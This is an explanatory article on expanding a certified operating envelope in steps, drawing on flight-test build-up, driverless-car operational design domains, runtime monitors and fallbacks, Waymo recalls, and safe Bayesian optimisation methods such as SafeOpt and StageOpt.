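# Gradually expanding a certified operating envelope as a deployment strategy for AI

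## What an operating envelope is and why it is widened in steps

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which the people responsible for a system accept it as safe to operate. The term comes from aviation, where the conditions are mostly speed, altitude and the loads that manoeuvres put on the airframe. A new aircraft starts with a small envelope, and test crews widen it flight by flight. Developers of driverless cars and general-purpose AI models now do something similar. They let a system do a little, look at what happened, and then let it do more.

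Suppose a test organisation has cleared an aircraft to fly at up to 400 knots and wants to clear it to 450. The operating envelope is every speed up to 400 knots. Crews may have flown only at 300, 350 and 380 knots, while engineers accepted the rest based on calculations and wind-tunnel results. The part of the envelope with direct evidence, from tests or from operation, is the verified region. Widening the envelope once, for example by raising the limit from 400 to 420 knots, is an expansion step. The claim that the aircraft will perform acceptably at 420 knots, before anybody has flown it at that speed, is an extrapolation, a prediction about conditions outside those that produced the evidence.

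Extrapolating to higher speeds is dangerous because an aircraft can fly smoothly at one speed and shake itself apart at a higher one. J.J. Meijer describes the mechanism, flutter, in a chapter of Stoliker's *Introduction to Flight Test Engineering* (1995). At a high enough speed, air forces and the structure's springiness and inertia combine to produce an oscillation that can grow until something breaks. So crews test milder conditions before harsher ones, which flight testers call build-up, and take smaller steps as they near the speed at which calculations predict trouble. If measurements and predictions disagree significantly, testing stops until somebody can explain why. Small steps shorten each extrapolation and let crews use each measurement to correct the prediction on which the next step depends.

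The envelope also determines how much freedom people have to change the plan during a test. Under one flight-test procedure, *Experimental and Engineering Test Operations*, a pilot and a test conductor may agree in mid-flight to try a manoeuvre that wasn't briefed, but only if it lies within the cleared envelope.

An operating envelope can cover less or more than the evidence behind it. The *Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD Recommendation Report* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that US airworthiness rules keep an airliner's maximum operating speed a set margin below the speed that crews have demonstrated in test dives. By contrast, users can type anything into a general-purpose AI model, so the evidence always covers less than the model's permitted use.

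### New conditions, more exposure, more authority

Taking an aircraft from 400 to 420 knots expands its use into new conditions, as does sending a driverless car into snow for the first time. Engineers of automated systems define the conditions a system is designed for, such as roads, speeds, weather and places, in an operational design domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes doing the same for AI systems in general.

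An operator can also increase exposure, the amount of operation counted in miles, hours, flights, patients or queries, without changing the conditions. When a fleet grows from five cars to five thousand, each trip stays the same, but the chance of at least one mishap rises. If every trip independently carries the same small probability q of a mishap, the chance of completing n trips without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were one in a million, for example, a thousand trips would carry about a 0.1 per cent chance of at least one mishap, and a million trips about 63 per cent.

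An operating envelope also covers authority, which is how much a system may do without a person's approval. A laboratory might begin with an AI system that suggests experiments to a chemist and end with one that runs them overnight without supervision. The room, the chemicals and the number of experiments could all stay the same.

A good safety record supports expansion only into conditions like those in which it was earned. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) requires that past trips come from the same distribution as future trips, in every respect that could affect whether a mishap occurs. The paper gives the example of a summer record, which is a poor sample for predicting winter. Another million summer miles would make the summer estimate more precise but wouldn't improve the winter one. A few good trips in each of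 twenty cities, on the other hand, suggest that nothing is grossly wrong in any of them, but they can't show that failures are rare enough for a large fleet.

Deciding when to give an AI system more authority is difficult because a record compiled under supervision reflects both the system and its supervisor. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for laboratories in which AI plans and runs experiments, proposes moving a system from human oversight to bounded autonomy once it has built up a sufficient incident-free history. This is sensible but incomplete. If a chemist quietly vetoed every bad idea the system had, the history is incident-free because of the chemist. The record supports the promotion only if it also counts the vetoes and includes an assessment of what would have happened without them.

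In practice, the kinds of expansion tend to happen together. An operator who deploys more copies of the same system has probably also changed the conditions it operates in. A larger fleet drives on streets that the pilot fleet never covered, and Bishop and colleagues note that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where its successors will operate. Giving a system more authority also changes its conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that greater autonomy goes with less predictable environments, and so with more situations that nobody prepared for.

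Authority also has more than one dimension. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) contrasts a system that plans novel experiments but needs a person to move the samples with one that runs an instrument around the clock on a fixed protocol. There is no useful answer to which has more autonomy, and the paper recommends that developers report separately who chooses the goal, who turns it into actions, what the physical controller can do and which constraints hold outside the model. It also recommends that developers test such systems in stages, starting with simulated or recorded data, then moving to trials with inert materials, supervised procedures with stop conditions fixed in advance, and finally deliberate faults and recovery from them. Developers should extend the unattended hours, the range of devices or the freedom to experiment only after completing these stages.

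What to limit depends on how the harm would come about. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers AI agents that propose changes to themselves, with each change going through a trial stage before it becomes permanent. The operator can limit exposure (the share of requests or the set of users), conditions (the kinds of data), or authority (the tools and the number of times the agent may use them). For an agent that only reads and summarises, sending part of the traffic to the changed version may be enough, since one bad summary among a thousand is a nuisance. An agent that can alter records may need a person's approval for each action, or a shadow mode in which its actions aren't carried out, because a single bad deletion could be disastrous however few requests the agent handles.

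### What "certified" can mean

People use the word "certified" for at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

In the mathematical sense, an algorithm certifies a region when it proves, under stated assumptions, that the system stays safe there. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a tool that works the same way. Given hypotheses H and a proposed inequality I, it must return either a checkable proof that H implies I or "unknown". The proof guarantees I for a real system only if H is true of that system. If H includes a limit on how sharply an aircraft's vibration can change between neighbouring speeds, and the real aircraft exceeds that limit, the aircraft can be in danger even though the proof is valid.

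A test organisation certifies in a different way, by clearing the system for use within limits. In *Flight Operating Limitations (FOLs) for Contractor Programs*, a company procedure for experimental aircraft, the limits on speed, altitude and manoeuvre come from a single controlled source, so that no crew has to choose between two versions. Anyone with relevant knowledge may propose a limit based on design analysis, laboratory work, ground tests or flights. Engineering and test managers and the project pilot must approve the company's own proposals. Removing a limit takes the same approvals as imposing it, plus a document that states how the team has met the condition originally set for removal. The clearance is a judgement by named people on mixed evidence, not a proof.

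It matters who those people are. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021) bars FAA crew members from approving their own risk plan for a medium-risk test they will fly, and sends high-risk plans to a manager. An AI company's decision to widen access to its own model is a clearance in this second sense, and the people who test the model, sell it and sign off on the wider access may all work for that company.

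The third meaning is that a regulator legally permits the operation. A proof alone does not grant this permission. A system can also hold a permit without a proof or a long record. Bishop and colleagues point out that Western civil aviation regulators ask the manufacturer to show that it followed high-quality development practices, rather than to demonstrate statistically that design faults in software will be rare enough.

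A safety case can connect the three. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A proof may supply one part of the case and test flights another, and a regulator can then read the full argument and disagree with it.

### Evidence that comes only from use

Operating a system creates risk, but it also provides most of the evidence that the system is safe.

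Testing beforehand can sometimes resolve this dilemma. But as Bishop and colleagues explain, safety requirements may be so strict that a system could fall short of them and still pass any feasible amount of testing. Machine learning makes this worse because it undermines the mature methods engineers use to check conventional software against a specification. Developers of AI systems may not even know what to test for. Traditional safety cases start from a full list of hazards, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls infeasible for AI because some capabilities and risks come to light only in conditions close to deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI favours gradual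 deployment and so has an interest in this conclusion, but a developer has little reason to invent gaps in its own tests.

Bishop and colleagues call the usual solution "confidence bootstrapping". A limited amount of confidence justifies a limited amount of operation, and if that goes well, it adds confidence, which justifies more operation. In each round, the operator has to show only that a mishap is unlikely before the next decision, not that the system is safe for its whole life. There are methods for calculating how much further operation a given record supports.

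The loop needs a starting point that flight data cannot provide, though. A test aircraft must take off and climb before it reaches its first test point, so engineers have to calculate a safe speed for that part of the flight, with a generous margin. The first step of every gradual deployment similarly rests on something other than a record of use, so it is a good place for a critic to start.

### Proof first, release at once, or steps

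There are two obvious alternatives to widening an envelope in steps. One is to prove the system safe before anybody uses it. A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases no tester would have thought of, and it requires no human test subjects. Where a single mishap would be intolerable, developers cannot rely on learning from mishaps, so proof looks like the only defensible standard. Proof may even be feasible for simple functions in controlled places. For example, engineers can hope to verify nearly completely a monitor that brakes a mine truck when the truck approaches a fixed obstacle too fast.

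The difficulty is in stating what to prove. *Math for AI safety* warns of a tool that correctly proves something weaker than its user intended. We can formally state that a truck stops before an obstacle, but we can't, at least for now, formally state that an assistant never gives harmful advice. A flawless proof of some similar statement could do more harm than a result of "unknown".

The other alternative is to release the system to everyone at once. Every copy has the same faults, so any harm they cause will already have occurred at full scale by the time the evidence comes in. Nobody knows in advance that a driverless car, for example, is safer than the drivers it would replace (the dilemma described earlier). Still, the case for general release is stronger than people usually allow. If the car really is safer, more people die with each month of delay. General release also gathers evidence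 faster, and from the full variety of users and places, which a small pilot cannot sample fairly. Going slowly may be unnecessary for a product whose failures are mild, visible and easy to undo.

Expanding the envelope in steps limits that harm but takes longer. The FAA's principles for AI safety in aviation include an incremental approach, in which the agency learns from experience and applies what it learns (FAA, 2024). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the deployment of AI agents as a governed stage, with criteria for release, update and retraction. Retraction matters because an operator who can only widen the envelope is just releasing the system slowly. The system also needs a fallback, a safe action it takes when it reaches the edge of its envelope. For example, a car pulls over, and a laboratory system stops and calls a person.

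OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends deploying in steps on the grounds that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Fortune (2025) reported an objection from Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He said that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. This is true, and smaller steps reduce the risk without eliminating it. The objection is also stronger outside aviation, because pedestrians, unlike test pilots, have not agreed to the risk.

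The governance researcher Robert Trager raised the other, more fundamental objection. He argued that gradual deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the last, but some new AI systems may differ a great deal from their predecessors. Flight testers can approach flutter gradually because the aircraft stays the same from one test point to the next and because the damping of its vibrations, which they can measure, usually gives some warning. If either condition is missing, a gradual approach is much less useful. A developer who gives a radically new model to a hundred trusted users has increased exposure only slightly, but may still be extrapolating very far from experience with earlier models.

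## Writing the envelope down and enforcing its edge

An aircraft's operating envelope fits on one diagram, with airspeed along the bottom and load factor up the side. Load factor is lift divided by weight. It equals 1 in level flight and 2 in a turn where everyone aboard feels twice as heavy. A curve on the left marks the stall, which limits how much lift the wing can produce at each speed. That maximum lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight can reach a load factor of at most (V/120)² at V knots, or 2.25 at 180 knots. A line across the top marks the highest load factor the structure can bear, typically 2.5 for an airliner, and a line on the right marks the highest permitted speed.

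A pilot or a computer can tell whether the aircraft is inside the envelope because instruments measure both airspeed and load factor. The diagram also shows how one limit depends on the other, which a list of separate ranges would not. This aircraft can fly at 120 knots and can pull a load factor of 2.5, but it can't do both at once.

### The operational design domain

No two numbers sum up the conditions a driverless car meets, so its operational design domain (ODD) lists them by category. California's regulations define an ODD as the domain in which an automated system "is designed to properly operate", including its area, types of road, speeds, weather, time of day and "other domain constraints". Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*, part of an August 2026 filing with the state's utilities commission, fills in the categories like this:

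| Category | Waymo's entry |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types that ride-hailing and delivery can reach, including freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks |
| Speeds | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | All hours of day and night |
| Area | A region drawn on a map |

Only the map and the snow clause exclude much. (California has since barred the cars from state freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.) The map is precise, but somebody has to decide how much snow is "widespread". Waymo also reserves the right to set tighter limits for some or all of its cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather. The cars may therefore operate inside a smaller envelope that the company can change from day to day, and an outsider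 can't tell from the filing whether a car was inside it on a given night.

Numerical limits are easier to check, provided something measures them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines an ODD for software that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Six ranges limit the aircraft's position and attitude, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 10 degrees of roll either way. The ODD also requires clear daylight and good weather. But the paper's monitor checked only the six ranges because the image data carried no record of the weather, so the weather requirement had no effect on what the software accepted.

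### Boundaries from experts and boundaries from data

Experts often draw a boundary by working back from hazards. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for a self-parking car. They started with a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object and traced its possible causes down to conditions that sensors can measure, such as light, rain, fog and speed. They then divided each condition into numerical bands. The worst of five fog bands, for example, is visibility below 60 metres. Every limit has a reason, so anyone who later wants to relax it knows what to check. But experts must guess where the thresholds lie and how conditions combine.

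Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance then refined their limits by having an algorithm learn rules from simulated drives. The results are a good reason to read learned rules before using them. Taken literally, the published rules put a car doing 60 km/h in dry weather both inside and outside the envelope under some lighting conditions. Under another pair of rules, fast driving in heavy rain is inside the envelope when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and outside it when visibility is better.

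In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) derive the whole boundary from records.

1. Collect records of operating conditions, each a point with one coordinate per condition (speed, altitude and so on). Label each point as inside or outside the envelope, and set some of the inside points aside for the last step.
2. Remove duplicates, so that a thousand recordings of one state count once.
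3. Place a bump over each remaining inside point. Its height is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the point measured in bump widths, so it falls from 1 towards 0. Bumps are wide where records lie close together and narrow around isolated ones.
4. Combine the heights α₁, α₂, … at any condition x into one score, α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)… If two bumps reach 0.6 and 0.5 at x and the rest are negligible, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
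5. Check the score at every known outside point. Where it is too high, shrink the bump that contributes most, and repeat until it is low enough.
6. Use the points set aside to choose a threshold, and count x as inside if its score reaches it. With a budget of 10 per cent, the chance of wrongly excluding a future inside condition is at most 10 per cent, provided that future conditions resemble the ones set aside.

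Christensen and colleagues tried this on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true envelope they already knew. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the envelope. With the 10 per cent budget, however, it erred towards caution, accepting only 59 per cent of the inside conditions for vertical manoeuvres and 46 per cent for horizontal ones, because the records did not cover the rest. A cruder method, which draws the smallest convex shape around all the records, wrongly accepted 55 per cent of test points from a region that the researchers had deliberately cut out. The method based on bumps accepted 4 per cent of those points, and about half a per cent once the researchers had labelled points from that region as outside.

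The 10 per cent budget limits only how often the method rejects good conditions. It doesn't guarantee safety, because it puts no limit on how often the method accepts bad ones. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the derived region shows where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If a fleet has often driven too fast in fog without an accident, the region will include that behaviour. It seems best to derive the shape of the boundary from data and have experts specify the points that must stay outside it.

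Neither kind of boundary describes how often each condition occurs, and a failure rate depends on that. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Wiesbrock therefore attaches frequencies to the categories of an ODD, adds rules for how they depend on each other (summer days are warmer, for instance), and draws test cases from the resulting model.

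An operator expanding a deployment can raise its risk without changing the envelope's boundary, by changing how often the system meets each condition. Suppose a car has a mishap on one in 1,000 rainy trips and one in 100,000 dry ones. Moving it from a city where 10 per cent of trips are rainy to one where 40 per cent are would nearly quadruple its overall mishap rate, even if its operational design domain (ODD) already included all rain.

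### An envelope for a general-purpose model

Heidy Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk without an operating envelope. Khlaaf proposes assessing each application separately, including its users, its interfaces, the groups of people it could harm and the assets it could damage.

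Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, offer a more exact format for AI agents in companies, with five parts. Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering. A program could check some of its entries much more easily than others:

| Part | Entry | Could a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | May flag transactions, file reports and escalate; may not approve loans or trade | Yes, by blocking every other action |
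| Domain | Money laundering, customer identity, sanctions | Only by interpreting free text |
| Safety properties | Verify identity before giving access to an account; never tell customers that the bank has reported them | The first, yes; the second only by interpreting what the agent writes |
| Governance rules | Named financial regulations | Some, such as reporting thresholds |
| Autonomy | Acts alone within its limits and escalates when unsure | Partly, if its confidence scores are reliable |

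An operator could also list in the envelope the permitted users and the safeguards that must be running. AI companies already give some groups of users more access than others. Tuan and Sanyal also require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy.

The inputs remain the hard part. A road network is finite and a car can locate itself on a map with one measurement, but text has no such map. A doctor and a poisoner can ask the same question about a toxin in the same words, and a user can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Agents that use tools have an even wider range of inputs. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) explains that each tool's output joins the text the agent works from and influences its later actions. Anyone who can write on a web page the agent reads can therefore supply part of its input.

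Limiting actions is more promising, at least for an agent with a few narrow tools. For a general-purpose agent with command-line access, a list of permitted tools offers little protection, since the command line alone allows almost anything a computer can do.

### Noticing the edge

A written boundary protects people only if the system detects when it has reached that boundary. In a safety case for driverless lorries, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides this task into three claims: the lorry classifies each condition correctly, recognises when conditions are no longer permitted, and carries out the fallback. If the lorry fails to detect heavy snow, the other two steps never begin, so the paper suggests tracking how often such failures occur.

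An image may meet every written condition and still be dangerous, either because it looks unlike anything in the training data or because it looks ordinary but the model gets it wrong. Dario and colleagues therefore ran three monitors in sequence. One checked whether conditions were within the ODD. Another flagged images whose brightness, colour saturation or similar properties were extreme compared with the training images. The last checked the model's internal values for patterns unlike those that accompany correct detections.

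The model made errors on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test images. Together the monitors caught about half of those errors, but they also rejected 39 per cent of the images the model read correctly. These figures imply that the error rate fell only to 17.7 per cent among the images that got through, so the monitors did little better than discarding images at random. When the researchers blurred the set moderately, the monitors rejected every image, including the 58 per cent that the model still read correctly.

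Dario and colleagues used a small model and simple monitors, but researchers who built more specialised monitors report a similar trade-off. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor that checks for signs that a car's laser-scanning software has missed an object. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that warns when a car's planned path is likely to end in a collision.

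| Monitor | Dangerous cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Runway images, all three monitors | 48% | 39% of good images |
| Missed objects, low sensitivity | 50% | 24% of good frames |
| Missed objects, high sensitivity | 95% | 76% of good frames |
| Missed objects, very high sensitivity | 99% | Over 91% of good frames |
| Collision risk, low sensitivity | 34–54% | One every 2 minutes |
| Collision risk, high sensitivity | 71–84% | One every 30 seconds |

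About 15 per cent of the frames in the missed-object test contained an error, so at 95 per cent sensitivity roughly four in five alarms were false, and a car couldn't brake for all of them. These figures may slightly overstate the problem, since software that misses an object in one frame may find it in the next. But the collision study had only 50 minutes of test driving, too little to measure the rates a deployed car would need, such as one false alarm an hour. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) notes that waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but also delays true ones.

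These monitors are useful as an extra layer, but they are too weak to justify an expansion step. An operator who says a monitor will catch the exceptions should show both rates, measured in the new conditions.

### Handing over and falling back

After an alarm, the system can hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have checked thoroughly, such as an emergency brake. It has to do so while the simpler controller can still prevent harm. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, and half a second's delay adds another 10, so the handover must come at least 50 metres before the obstacle.

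*Safe-SDL* proposes correcting commands continuously instead. A filter sits between the AI system and the laboratory equipment and replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The filter tracks a safety margin h, for example 150 °C minus the current temperature, and lets it shrink no faster than γh, where γ is a constant that engineers choose. If γ is 0.1 per minute and the reactor is at 140 °C, the temperature may rise by at most 1 °C a minute. At 149 °C it may rise by only 0.1 °C a minute. If the AI system requests 5 °C a minute at 140 °C, the filter reduces the rate to 1 °C a minute. The guarantee that the reactor stays within its limit depends on an accurate model of the reactor and on cooling strong enough to carry out the correction. A temperature filter also doesn't prevent the AI system from mixing incompatible chemicals.

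If no correction is enough, the system needs its fallback. Waymo designs its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, when they meet conditions outside their operating limits. Stopping may not always be the best choice. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes faults after which a car should keep driving with reduced capability from faults after which it only needs to stop. Different equipment has to keep working in each case.

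*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a scheme in which a robot that leaves its ODD loses every later safety guarantee and must start its fallback. The fallback needs its own evidence because it runs in conditions that the rest of the evidence doesn't cover. How many false alarms an operator can accept also depends on how disruptive or dangerous the fallback is. Landing software can discard one image and use the next, but a car that stops in a fast lane because of a false alarm creates a new hazard.

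### A hazard with no category

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down, drove into the water and was swept away (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 cars. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the cars might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross. The defect was in how the software responded after detecting the water, so better sensing alone wouldn't have fixed it.

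The California filing didn't apply in Texas, but its categories show how an ODD can omit such a hazard. The road type, speed limit, rain and time of day are all within the ODD, so a car could drive into a flood without crossing any written boundary, and nothing would trigger the fallback. A rainfall limit would be only a rough safeguard, since water can collect miles from where the rain fell and remain after the rain stops.

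As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather-related limits and updated its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA. But the weather entry in the August filing has the same wording as in March 2025, so the publicly stated ODD still included all rain even though the company had narrowed the envelope its cars worked in.

Floods are one case among several. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on before its passengers had finished getting on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers a later recall involving freeway construction zones, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports another involving police hand signals. Software agents have the same problem. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank, where it missed two matches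 with a UN sanctions list because a spelling rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Checking names against sanctions lists was the agent's job, so no limit on its permissions would have prevented the error.

Reviewers can catch some of these gaps by checking, for each known hazard, which written limit would keep the system away from it or which tested behaviour would deal with it. Limiting exposure also helps with hazards nobody has thought of, which this check can't cover, although the operator of a small fleet will probably take longer to discover the gap.

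## Choosing the next setting to test from data

Once an envelope has a written edge, an algorithm can choose where to test next and check beforehand that the test will be safe, provided that a setting consists of a few numbers and every test returns a safety score. A setting could be a speed, a dose or the strength with which a controller corrects errors. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind. In the original version, one score measures both how safe and how good a setting is, and it must never fall below a threshold.

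### From measurements to a certified set

SafeOpt needs a predicted score for each untested setting and a measure of how much to trust that prediction. Both come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which scores at nearby settings are correlated. Engineers choose a formula, called the kernel, for how the correlation fades with distance. A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance in units of a "length-scale" that they also choose.

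Suppose the model starts by predicting 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1, and an almost noise-free test then returns a score of 1. At distance d from that test, the prediction becomes k, the correlation the model assumes between scores at two settings d apart, and the standard deviation becomes √(1 − k²). Half a length-scale away, the prediction is 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.47. Two length-scales away, it is 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the test reveals almost nothing there.

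The algorithm then works like this:

1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Give every setting a range, which is the prediction plus or minus β standard deviations. If an earlier round gave a tighter limit, keep it.
3. Certify neighbours. If the score can change by at most L per unit of distance, a certified setting with lower bound ℓ also certifies every setting at distance r for which ℓ − L × r is at least the threshold.
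4. Mark each certified setting that might expand the set, meaning that a score at the top of its range would certify something new.
5. Mark each certified setting that might be the best, meaning that the top of its range is at least as high as every certified setting's lower bound.
6. Test the marked setting with the widest range, update the model and repeat from step 2.
7. Stop when every marked range is narrower than a chosen tolerance ε, and return the certified setting with the highest lower bound.

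For example, suppose the score must not fall below 0 and can change by at most 2 per unit. Tests at setting 1.0 put the score there between 0.6 and 0.8. Even if it is only 0.6 and falls as fast as it can, it takes 0.3 units to reach 0, so SafeOpt certifies settings up to 1.3. The score at 1.3 is still uncertain, say between −0.1 and 1.1 according to the model, and a result of 1.1 would certify settings up to 1.85. SafeOpt therefore tests 1.3 next. If the test raises the lower bound there to 0.4, the certified set extends to 1.5. A lower bound of 0.1 at 1.5 would then add only 0.05. The steps shrink as the lower bound approaches 0, much as flight crews take smaller steps near a predicted flutter speed.

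Step 4 matters because always testing the certified setting with the highest upper bound can miss better settings. Sui and colleagues tried this simpler rule on randomly generated functions, and it sometimes got stuck at a mediocre setting. The settings at the edge of the certified set had upper bounds too low for the rule to choose them, but testing them would have allowed better settings to be certified.

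### The guarantee and its assumptions

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no test in the entire run falls below the threshold. The user chooses δ, for example 1 per cent. The same theorem guarantees that after a calculable number of tests, SafeOpt finds a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. That number grows with the number of reachable settings, and halving ε at least quadruples it. SafeOpt won't find a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe gap.

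The proof needs all of the following:

- Every setting in the starting set really is safe.
- The score never changes by more than L per unit of distance.
- The "norm" of the score function is below a known limit B. The norm is a number that grows as the function becomes taller and more wiggly, relative to the chosen kernel.
- Measurement errors average out to zero and never exceed a known size.
- The multiplier β is large enough, according to a formula that includes B and δ.

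The function must also stay the same throughout the run, so the proof doesn't cover a machine that wears out or a patient who recovers.

If L is too low, the certificates no longer guarantee safety. Suppose the score in the example can really change by 5 per unit. A score of 0.6 at setting 1.0 could then reach 0 at 1.12 and be as low as −0.9 at 1.3, the setting SafeOpt tests next. Earlier tests may also give no warning. If the score fell only to 0.4 at 1.3 and then started to drop at 5 per unit, it would cross 0 at 1.38 and reach −0.6 at 1.5, which was certified as safe.

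An engineer may know a rate limit for a heater or a motor, but nobody has a comparable limit on how much the harm from an AI model can change when its users, tools or instructions change. It also isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two sets of instructions. Distances can sometimes come from data. In a test on film recommendations, Sui and colleagues described each film by 20 numbers derived from other people's ratings, and SafeOpt very rarely suggested a film that the user had rated below the threshold. But a bad film does little harm, and similar ratings are weak evidence that two uses of an AI model are equally safe.

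### A drone and a patient

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause were the first to run SafeOpt on a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). In each test, a small four-rotor drone had five seconds to move one metre. Two numbers determined how strongly it reacted to its position and speed. The researchers gave the algorithm 10,000 combinations of these numbers to choose from, deliberately including some that were certain to cause a crash. The algorithm started from a combination that was stable but performed poorly.

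The first three tests stayed close to the starting combination, and later ones spread out. After 30 tests, the algorithm had found a controller that moved the drone quickly and smoothly, and none of the tests had fallen below the threshold for flying performance. An ordinary optimiser would have begun with a combination that makes the drone unstable. Performance served as a proxy for safety because unstable controllers usually perform badly. This works for stability but not for collisions, since a controller could score well and still fly the drone into a wall.

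Spinal-cord stimulation is a harder case because a bad setting can hurt somebody. Sui and colleagues first tried SafeOpt on a model fitted to 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations. For a human patient, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a variant called StageOpt, which first expands the certified set and then searches inside it for the best setting. This helps when safety and benefit need different measurements. For instance, doctors can check only whether a stimulus is comfortable during the first stage and measure its benefit later. In simulations, StageOpt expanded the set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

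The patient was paralysed in all four limbs and carried out 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. StageOpt chose the pattern of active electrodes on a 32-channel implant, and the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for each pattern. StageOpt never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 rounds, and after about 400 its patterns were clearly better than the physicians' best choice. This is impressive for a single patient, but StageOpt assumes that the patient's response doesn't change over the ten weeks, and some of the late improvement could be due to recovery or practice.

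### Expanding only where it helps

Both algorithms test parts of the boundary that may never matter. If the best setting is in the middle of the certified set, there is little reason to locate the set's boundary exactly. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) avoids these unnecessary tests with GoOSE, an add-on for ordinary optimisers that do not account for safety themselves.

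GoOSE keeps a set of settings it has certified and a larger set that also includes settings further tests might certify. The optimiser proposes a setting from the larger set. If the proposal is already certified, GoOSE tests it. Otherwise, GoOSE tests certified settings that could help show whether the proposal is safe, until it can certify the proposal or rule it out. In simulations with one and two adjustable numbers, GoOSE approached the best setting faster than SafeOpt or StageOpt, especially with two, where the boundary of the certified set is longer and more of it is irrelevant to finding the best setting.

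This variant is the most useful for widening a deployment because it starts from a reason to expand. For example, an operator who wants to serve the airport needs evidence about the roads that lead there and can test the rest of the city later.

None of these methods can cross an unsafe gap. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) reaches separate safe regions by trying uncertified controllers. During certified runs, the algorithm records each state the machine passes through and the controller that handled it safely. During an uncertified trial, it keeps checking whether any of those controllers could still take over from the machine's current state with the required margin. If none could, it ends the trial by switching to the one with the most margin.

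This works only if sensors measure the machine's state often enough and engineers know how far that state can move between measurements. The harm must also depend on the state at a given moment, such as the distance to a wall. A limit on total damage over a run wouldn't qualify, because a takeover can't undo damage already done.

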